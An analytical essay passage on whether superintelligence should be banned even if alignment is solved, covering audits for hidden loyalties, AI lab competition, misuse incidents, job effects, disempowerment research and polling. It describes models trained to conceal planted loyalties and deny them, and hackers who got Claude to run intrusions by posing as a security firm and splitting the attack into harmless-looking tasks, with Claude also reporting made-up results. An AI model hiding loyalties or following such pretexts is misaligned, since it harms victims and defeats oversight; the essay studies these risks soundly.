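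Training an AI to refuse some requests doesn't determine whom it will protect. One developer could train a model to refuse to help with a coup, and another could train a model to refuse to help anyone who wants to resist one. Both models might be perfectly aligned with their operators.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Researchers have trained models to have a secret, then asked other people or AIs to find it, to see whether anyone could detect a hidden loyalty.

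In one such game, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate. Only the three teams with access to the training data discovered it. An army that bought a model from a company would be in a similar position to the fourth team unless the company had to hand over its training data. But the hidden objective in this game was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, and a loyalty to a particular person might be easier or harder to find.

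In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and built an AI investigator to look for them. The investigator's success depended heavily on the training method. The behaviours were harder to find in models trained on examples of them than in models trained on documents describing them, and harder still when a model was also trained not to admit to them. Tools that worked well on their own did not always help the investigator.

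Loyalties that appear only in rare circumstances are especially hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that investigators rarely detected a planted loyalty to one politician by questioning the model alone, even when they knew who the politician was.

Investigators may have failed in some of these cases because the planted behaviour was barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. A would-be dictator might likewise have trouble planting a loyalty that works when needed, since they could rarely test it without attracting attention.

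*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers should prioritize defending against such loyalties. At present a government would be unwise to rely on outside testing alone. A developer could help inspectors by showing them exactly how it trained the model, but a developer with something to hide wouldn't do so.

### Effects on a whole society

These experiments test what a present-day AI does for one person, or whether one AI is hiding something, so they are most useful for judging the risks of misuse and persuasion, where a single person with new abilities can be dangerous. They are less useful for judging the risk of a coup, because no experiment gave anyone exclusive access to the best AI or control of an army.

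Experiments with obedient systems provide almost no evidence about gradual disempowerment. In the biology trial, giving half the students a chatbot didn't make the students less useful to their government. To test whether a government neglects people it no longer needs, researchers would have to replace most of a country's workers and leave a similar country alone. Even then, the effects of neglect, such as worse schools, might take decades to appear.

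Lock-in is even harder to test. The longest follow-up in these experiments was ten months, and by then people had mostly returned to their old opinions. That is mildly reassuring about arguments over British policy, but those people were free to talk to someone else afterwards. A regime that controlled every AI its citizens spoke to could prevent that.

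## What the record of deployed systems and the AI industry shows

Companies already compete to build the best AI, governments decide how closely to watch them, and hundreds of millions of people use their systems. This record is a partial test of the assumptions behind the arguments for a ban, although every system in it is much weaker than a superintelligence.

### How long anyone stays ahead

A coup by an AI company is more plausible if one developer's lead over the rest is growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for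 100 days.

The race is less open than this suggests, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 led for the next 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led again from April to November 2025, and replaced its own leading model three times before Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. Some changes of lead also mean very little. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro the next month by 153.7 points to 153.5, well within the margin of error.

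Every leading AI model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. This estimate treats an open model as caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks even this may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen, and companies don't always release their best closed models. Using a different index in June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model by then scored 60 to its 51.

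These figures support Ramez Naam's view that many AIs could keep each other in check. The economist Brad DeLong draws a similar conclusion about profits. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, he writes that if the top model's lead over its competitors has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the winner no longer takes everything.

The price of computing helps to explain why so few companies compete for the lead. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used 5.8 × 10^24 to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, Grok 4 cost about $700 million to train and Kimi K2.5 about $8 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scores slightly higher. Catching up with a rival seems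 to be far cheaper than getting there first, and the lag should stay short as long as that remains true.

A seven-week lead might be long enough for a coup if AI took over AI research. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so seven weeks is now worth about two points. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, and one company automated seven weeks before its rivals, it would make 70 weeks of progress at the present speed in that time, or almost 19 points. That is roughly the difference between o1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out 17 months later. The rivals would then speed up too, but they would remain 19 points behind for as long as everyone kept up the new pace.

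Nobody knows whether a tenfold increase is realistic, since a shortage of chips or slow experiments might prevent it. There are some signs of a smaller increase. Epoch AI looked at the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors merged a very large piece of work rose in a year from about 2% to about 8%. Progress on the capabilities index has not sped up to match, so more code may not mean much faster research.

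### Models that only some people may use

Epoch's index is least informative about the models that matter most to the coup argument, which are the ones companies keep to themselves. It lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that broke into simulated networks, but gives no score for it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had let only a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, use Mythos, and had just added another 150 organisations. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Astra in September. The public can use the model, but according to Axios only a small group of testers has access to its full hacking abilities.

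Both companies restricted access to limit misuse, which may well have helped. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), disclosures of severe software flaws rose sharply around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had already been using the model before then. If they found many of those flaws, they could repair them before criminals had an equally good tool.

It also means that a company chose which banks would be safe first. Hospitals that weren't on the list and governments that Anthropic didn't invite had to wait. So far private companies have made this choice between few operators and many, apparently with good intentions, but they may not be able to for much longer. If open-weight models are four to six months behind in hacking too, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as a restricted one within a year of the restricted model's announcement.

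The American government wants early access too. In June, President Trump signed an executive order in which he asked developers to give federal agencies advanced models a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Early access lets officials look for dangers before the public can use a model, but it would also give a president who wanted to misuse the model a month's head start.

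### Who checks the companies

Even a company with a long lead would be less dangerous if someone could stop its leaders from abusing that lead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks: it will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, an internal team will make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess both, and an independent board committee will receive all their reports.

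None of these promises is binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government won't appoint the auditors or prescribe how they should test. Each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditors.

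A stricter version would still do little about power concentration, because the accord is almost entirely about alignment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Companies must ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" and that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". Under this wording, an auditor would have nothing to report if a chief executive deliberately used a model to hack into the Pentagon. None of the four layers limits what a company's leaders may ask their own models to do.

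The board committee is the most likely of the four to restrain a chief executive, but boards don't always succeed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. One can read this as a failure of oversight or as a workforce successfully correcting its board. Either way, the employees decided the matter because the company couldn't operate without them, which would not be true of a company that had automated its research.

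Outside auditors catch a good deal of fraud in ordinary business, where the law requires audits and courts can punish auditors. But Enron had both an outside auditor and an independent audit committee, so neither guarantees that fraud will be caught.

Governments have done more since September, but little of it limits the companies' power. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes new California laws for approving AI auditors and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would turn many of the accord's principles into law. The firm also points out that companies that meet to set common standards may break competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI down.

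On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early February 2027. In November the Justice Department announced a separate task force to pursue people who misuse AI and to advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, this task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges in cases involving AI. That may make enforcement more consistent, but it also lets political appointees see every such case early, including cases against companies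 the president favours.

Another order from 29 September may cause trouble for advocates of a ban. It directs federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. If Congress adopted a definition that covered ordinary chatbots, a bill to ban superintelligence would sound like a bill to ban all AI.

### Misuse so far

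People are misusing AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who broke into a small number of their targets.

The hackers chose the targets and built a system for giving Claude orders. They told Claude it was working for a security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. (Much the same trick worked on Claude in Hall's test, when it improved a program whose purpose was to punish critics.) Claude then explored the networks, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of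 the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made false claims, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or saying it had found secrets that were already public.

If people do 15% of the work and AI does the rest, ten hackers can do as much as 67 could without AI, provided they don't lose too much time to passwords the AI made up. For a government that already employs thousands of hackers, this saves labor but doesn't add a new capability. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

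Less skilled criminals have benefited more. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which files to take and how much to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical ability had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks, using commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools. But the attackers got in mostly by guessing weak passwords, and they moved on to easier targets when a network was well defended.

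This is good evidence that obedient AI can make incompetent people competent, which is one premise of the misuse argument, and that ordinary defences still work against those people.

These criminals wanted money or secrets, but the misuse argument is mainly about people who want to kill. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man who believed that human life should not exist blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. He is a close real-world example of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. According to prosecutors, another man who shared his views had sent him a large quantity of chemicals, so materials may have mattered more than anything the AI told him.

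As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet used a chatbot to kill people in large numbers. But chatbots have been popular for only about four years. If the chance of such an attack were 53% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of four years without one. A record this short can rule out only a very high risk, and it is even weaker evidence about what future models would make possible.

Threat reports are also incomplete, because companies can describe only the misuse they catch. Anthropic can read suspicious requests to Claude, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people ask it on their own computers.

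### The first jobs to go

If people lose influence because employers no longer need them, employment should fall first among those whose work AI does best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this in payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The decline was steepest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do those tasks.

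In an August 2026 update, the three economists estimated that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they still found no widespread displacement.

AI is a plausible cause. A new graduate's knowledge comes mostly from textbooks, and a language model can supply that. It usually can't supply what a programmer has learned in twenty years on the job, such as why the company's billing system breaks every January. But remote work might have produced a similar pattern, because most jobs that AI can do are desk jobs that people can do from home, where beginners learn less from their colleagues. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers at a large company got more comments on their code if they sat near their teammates, and that this mattered most for junior engineers. An employer whose staff work from home therefore has a reason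 to hire experienced people even without AI.

In 2025, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found the decline when they looked only at occupations that are hard to do remotely, so remote work probably explains at most part of it. Interest rates also rose and technology companies reversed their pandemic hiring at about the time ChatGPT came out, but the economists tried to allow for changes that affected whole firms and found a similar result when they excluded technology companies.

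Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would be weak evidence of lost influence. Most people in their early twenties still have jobs, and those who are citizens can vote. The finding is more worrying as an early sign that professions may stop training people and come to depend on AI.

### Letting a chatbot decide

People can also give up influence voluntarily by letting AI make their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the team work at Anthropic or have worked on gradual disempowerment before.

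The researchers consider a person disempowered if they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. One conversation rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed someone's delusion that the government was plotting against them. It had severe potential to distort actions if the person handed over many of their decisions to Claude. Losing a skill isn't enough to count as disempowerment by this standard, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS hasn't lost any power that matters.

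Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. But at the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 conversations daily with severe potential to distort beliefs. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

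Some people were clearly harmed. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them never expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actual distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't necessarily go back and tell it.

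Another AI model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. But the scale has only four levels, so two people choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. The sample also covers only one week of one company's chatbot, Claude, and people who use Claude to write software may not resemble those who use other chatbots for companionship.

The researchers looked for a trend in a different set of conversations, which people had sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but people may have come to trust AI more, or a different sort of person may have started sending feedback.

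None of this measures political influence. Someone who lets Claude write their romantic messages can still go on strike. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, but they suggest how this kind of reliance on AI could lead to it. People will compete for work with people who use AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If those who let AI make their judgements get more done, they will win the jobs, and the economy will increasingly run on judgements that no person fully made.

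Better alignment might not prevent this disempowerment. Users rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. In most of the conversations that distorted value judgements, users had asked Claude outright who was right, so a model that reliably gave them what they wanted would have told them.

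## What surveys of the public and of experts show

People who rely on chatbots may still oppose building a superintelligence. Pollsters have asked many times since 2025 whether people want one built, mostly in the United States. In nearly all of these polls, respondents had good reason to think that nobody could control such a system, so their answers are only a rough guide to what people would want if alignment were solved.

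### "Until it is safe" and "never"

The most useful poll is still the one the Future of Life Institute published with its statement in October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. It told them that "superhuman AI" would significantly outperform the best humans on virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Then it asked how such AI should be developed.

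Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents said superintelligence should never be developed, and another 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Campaigners usually add these together and report that 64% are opposed. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as quickly as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed 16% as ambiguous.

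If alignment were solved, many of the 34% who said "until it is safe" would have what they asked for, but the 30% who said "never" might not change their minds. Neither number is firm. Some people probably said "never" because they can't imagine anyone controlling a superintelligence, and they might relent if someone did. Some who said "until it is safe" may also have wanted protection from the people in charge of it. The figures show only that a majority supported a ban with conditions and fewer than a third supported a permanent one.

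Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This is true only in the sense that 5% chose "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people who were happy with ordinary commercial development and people who weren't sure.

The same adults were less strict about "expert-level AI", which would perform about as well as skilled professionals. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% said it should never be developed and 40% said it should wait until it is controllable and safe. The share who said "never" was nearly twice as high for AI that would be better than people. Perhaps people object to being surpassed, or perhaps they think a smarter AI would be harder to control.

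Later polls mostly don't separate people who never want superintelligence built from people who would accept it once it can be controlled. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People who never want it built would presumably agree with that too, so the result doesn't show how many would still object after control was demonstrated.

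In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. This suggests the American results aren't unique to America, though ControlAI was already campaigning for a ban.

### Reasons that would outlast the control problem

Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate several reasons for not developing superhuman AI. About two thirds thought each was a good reason:

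| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | Share calling it a good reason |
|---|---|
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Possible human extinction | 66% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

Concentrated power and the replacement of human decision-making would still be problems if alignment were solved, and respondents rated them almost as highly as loss of control. But respondents rated each reason separately, and many probably approved of them all. At least 31% must have accepted both loss of control and concentrated power as good reasons. Anywhere from zero to 34% could have accepted concentrated power but not loss of control. We would need to know that share, and how strongly those people felt, to estimate how much opposition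 would remain if alignment were solved.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. People using AI was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worry about AI harming people on its own, but even more worry about people misusing it.

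Those results support the misuse argument, since solving alignment would leave the more common fear in place. But people who worry about misuse may be thinking of fake videos or stolen passwords, not superintelligence. A question's wording can also mix fear of misuse with fear of misalignment. In September 2025, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes, but we can't tell which danger they had in mind, because a criminal could use AI for blackmail and a misaligned AI could also blackmail people on its own.

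The Future of Life Institute also cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 74% were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies and 37% were concerned that it would end the human race. Fear of extinction may have grown since then. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, though that is easier to agree with than the claim that AI would end the human race.

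*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast*, a Los Angeles Times report, describes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. An aligned AI would at least partly meet the demand for control, but it might make workers harder to protect.

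The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans what they thought of the good future that AI companies promise. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) concludes that they don't find it desirable. This is better evidence of how the public views an aligned superintelligence than any question about losing control, but people can dislike that future without wanting the law to forbid it.

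### What AI researchers worry about

Researchers have asked experts about misuse and misalignment separately for longer than they have asked the public. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, asking how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. Of these, 73% thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was deserved for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, and 71% for AI making economic inequality worse. Even more were this concerned about false information and the manipulation of public opinion. Fewer were this concerned about scenarios in which a powerful AI had the wrong goals.

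AI researchers, like the public, worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. But a researcher might rate misalignment lower because it seems less likely, even if it would be far worse. The questions also weren't limited to superintelligence. A dictator can use face recognition to control people, so 73% is not the share of researchers who think an aligned superintelligence would produce a dictatorship. The answers are three years old and come from the minority of researchers who chose to reply.

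In a smaller survey, published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance about catastrophe directly, and 75 (56%) replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various causes were. They spread the probability fairly evenly across the causes, which included misuse and war as well as several kinds of misalignment. It is striking that people who mostly worked on alignment or its politics didn't put nearly all the probability on misalignment. But neither survey asked whether to ban an aligned superintelligence, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on political risks such as coups.

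### Whom people would trust with it

A superintelligence aligned to its operator is only as trustworthy as that operator, and most Americans don't trust the likely operators. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. In a Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". The campaign group Demand Progress commissioned the Tavern poll, but trust was also low in the independent Quinnipiac and Gallup polls.

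In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024, 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 53% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the public, the figures were 59% and 62%.

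Opinion abroad is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that one country could build superintelligence on behalf of the world. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. These are the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, and most people in the typical surveyed country didn't trust either of them even to regulate today's AI.

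Bryson Gillette asked respondents who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. They favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. No international scientific organisation has the money to build a superintelligence or the power to stop others from building one.

### How the alternative changes the answer

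The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how easily a pollster can find a majority for or against a ban by changing the alternative offered. It asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

The standards in that question would require guardrails against AI being used to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Voters may have assumed the guardrails would work, which would have given them little reason to prefer a ban. The proposed ban was also much broader than one on superintelligence. The result is good evidence that most voters don't want to stop all progress in AI, but weaker evidence about whether they would support a law that leaves most AI legal.

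Other polls show similar results. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026 and, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to carry on and 22% didn't know. Some people who chose a pause would probably have chosen "slow down" if the poll had offered it.

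Asking about several policies at once can also hide differences in support for each. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal, and more than two thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. But someone who supported its temporary pause but not its permanent ban might still have said yes.

Many of these polls come from organisations that take a position on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban, and the AI Policy Institute's report plainly favours mandatory standards. Each found majority support for roughly what it recommends. The results may still be accurate, and universities and news organisations have found just as much anxiety about AI, but the organisations' positions are a reason to read the poll questions before quoting the percentages.

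Most people also know little about superintelligence, so they may be forming an opinion while they answer. Among those who scored best on Bryson Gillette's 16-question test of what AI can already do, 72% said superhuman AI should wait until it is safe or never be built, compared with 49% of those who scored worst. But the test partly favored people who already thought AI was dangerous, because scoring well required knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. The gap therefore may not mean that informed people are more cautious. People who called themselves advanced or expert were more relaxed, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

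None of these people had to give anything up by answering as they did. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. That question at least mentions a downside, but a harder one would ask whether people would still support a ban if it delayed a treatment for their own illness by ten years. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so some supporters of a ban would presumably hesitate.

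### What could count as strong public buy-in

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for public support for building superintelligence, which is more than an absence of opposition. In the 2025 poll, 16% were already in favour, 34% wanted to wait for safety, and 30% said never. If alignment were solved and everyone who had wanted to wait said yes, support would reach 50%, with 30% still saying never. If everyone in the ambiguous group also said yes, support would reach 66%. Even on these generous assumptions, it would be arguable whether the buy-in was strong.

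A reasonable threshold might be two thirds of all adults, counting people who don't know as not having agreed. A well-run poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so roughly 70% of respondents would have to be in favour to show that the threshold had been met. A single poll wouldn't be enough, though, because support that could disappear after an election is a poor basis for a decision that nobody may be able to reverse. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence had barely moved, so the change probably had more to do with who was president than with AI.

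The question would have to describe a particular plan, including who would control the system, who could overrule them and how everyone else would make a living. Most people would say yes to "Do you support safe superintelligence?", but we would learn very little from their answers. People should also hear the best arguments on both sides before they answer, as they do in the University of Maryland's "public consultations". In one consultation, after weighing arguments for and against, 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was down from 81% in 2024 but was still a large majority in both parties. The same method would work for superintelligence, although the arguments against a ban would be stronger because some people expect superintelligence to bring benefits that autonomous weapons would not, such as a cure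 for cancer.

Companies with persuasive AI could try to sway such a survey by campaigning just before it. Since AI's effect on opinions mostly wore off within months in the British experiments, one precaution would be to repeat the survey a year later and ban AI campaigning in between. The survey would also have to cover far more than America and report each country's results separately, so that support in one country couldn't offset opposition in another. In a dictatorship, people may not dare to tell a pollster what they think, and surveying more of them wouldn't solve that problem.

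## Whether a ban is the right remedy

If people could build a superintelligence that did what they wanted, they could ask it to solve the problems that remain after alignment. It might design a constitution that no president could get around, develop vaccines for engineered diseases before the diseases exist, and work out what we owe to animals. A ban would deprive us of the best adviser we could have on all four dangers.

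### Asking the machine for help

Michael Dickens replies in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026) that this plan runs into a dilemma. If the superintelligence's values are fixed for good, people have to settle the moral questions before they build it, because they can't correct a mistake afterwards. If it is corrigible, they can take their time over those questions and use its help. But then the first person to get hold of it could use it to take over the world, and if everybody gets one, some people will use theirs to do enormous harm. Dickens concludes that we would have to solve at least misuse and power concentration before relying on a superintelligence to help with the other problems.

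One reader called this a false dichotomy, arguing that a superintelligence could refuse to help with power grabs and still let people change its values, as long as several independent parties agreed through a legitimate process. This closely resembles AI that is corrigible to lawful institutions. Dickens doubts that anyone knows how to build it, and adds that any value people can't change has to be right the first time, since even a small error could leave the world stuck with a bad future.

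His first doubt disappears if alignment is solved, because engineers could then make the machine wait for three signatures. His second doubt remains because somebody has to decide whose signatures count, and if the machine enforces the wrong list forever, the world will be governed by rules that nobody can amend. The first developer is also not obliged to choose this design. The reader who proposed it still thinks we should pause or slow down.

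Another reader argued that a superintelligence that fully shares your values will solve every problem as you see it. If you dislike unemployment, it will find people work, and if you think you have too much power, it will share that power out. On this view, the only remaining danger is that it will share somebody else's values, so the deep problems reduce to a political struggle over whose values it will have. Dickens admitted that he had overlooked the possibility of a good person acquiring absolute power. But he thinks good people have practically no chance of winning such a struggle, because the winners will be those who most want power. That may be too pessimistic, since George Washington gave up power twice, but it would be rash to rely on the winner doing the same.

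A superintelligence would by definition be better at philosophy than we are, but it might still not be good enough for decisions that last a million years. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, points out that developers can train an AI in mathematics by checking its answers, but can judge its philosophy only by asking people for their opinions. The AI may then learn to please the judges instead of finding the truth.

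### Eight problems at once

Dickens lists eight post-alignment problems: misuse, the treatment of animals, the welfare of AIs, conflicts that cause vast suffering, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, power grabs by malevolent people, and moral error. He argues that the future could be catastrophically bad if even one of them remains unsolved.

Suppose people have a 90% chance of solving each of the eight problems in time, and solving one does not affect the chance of solving the others. The chance of solving all eight is then 0.9^8, or about 43%.

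The problems aren't independent. A government competent enough to prevent coups is probably also better than most at preventing engineered plagues. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the world handles AI sensibly and solves each problem with probability 0.98, and a 20% chance that it handles AI badly and solves each with probability 0.58. Each problem still has a 90% chance of being solved, but the chance of solving all eight rises to 68%. If the world always solved either all of them or none, that chance would be 90%.

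But solutions can also conflict. Limiting superintelligence to a few trusted operators helps to prevent misuse but makes a coup easier. At the extreme, if the world never fails at more than one problem, the eight 10% chances of failure add up to 80%, which leaves only a 20% chance of solving everything. A 90% chance of solving each problem is therefore compatible with anything from a 20% to a 90% chance of solving them all, and 43% is one point in that range. The number eight is also somewhat arbitrary, because mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment overlap, and some people wouldn't count the mistreatment of AIs as a failure on the scale of a permanent dictatorship.

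The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies. If the eight problems are independent, completely solving one of them would raise the overall chance of success from 43% to 48%. A pause that halved the risk of failure for every problem would raise it to 66%. This is why Dickens prefers a pause to working on the problems one by one. He isn't certain that campaigning for a pause is the most cost-effective option, because a global pause would be hard to achieve, but he expects it to be easier than solving every problem in a short time.

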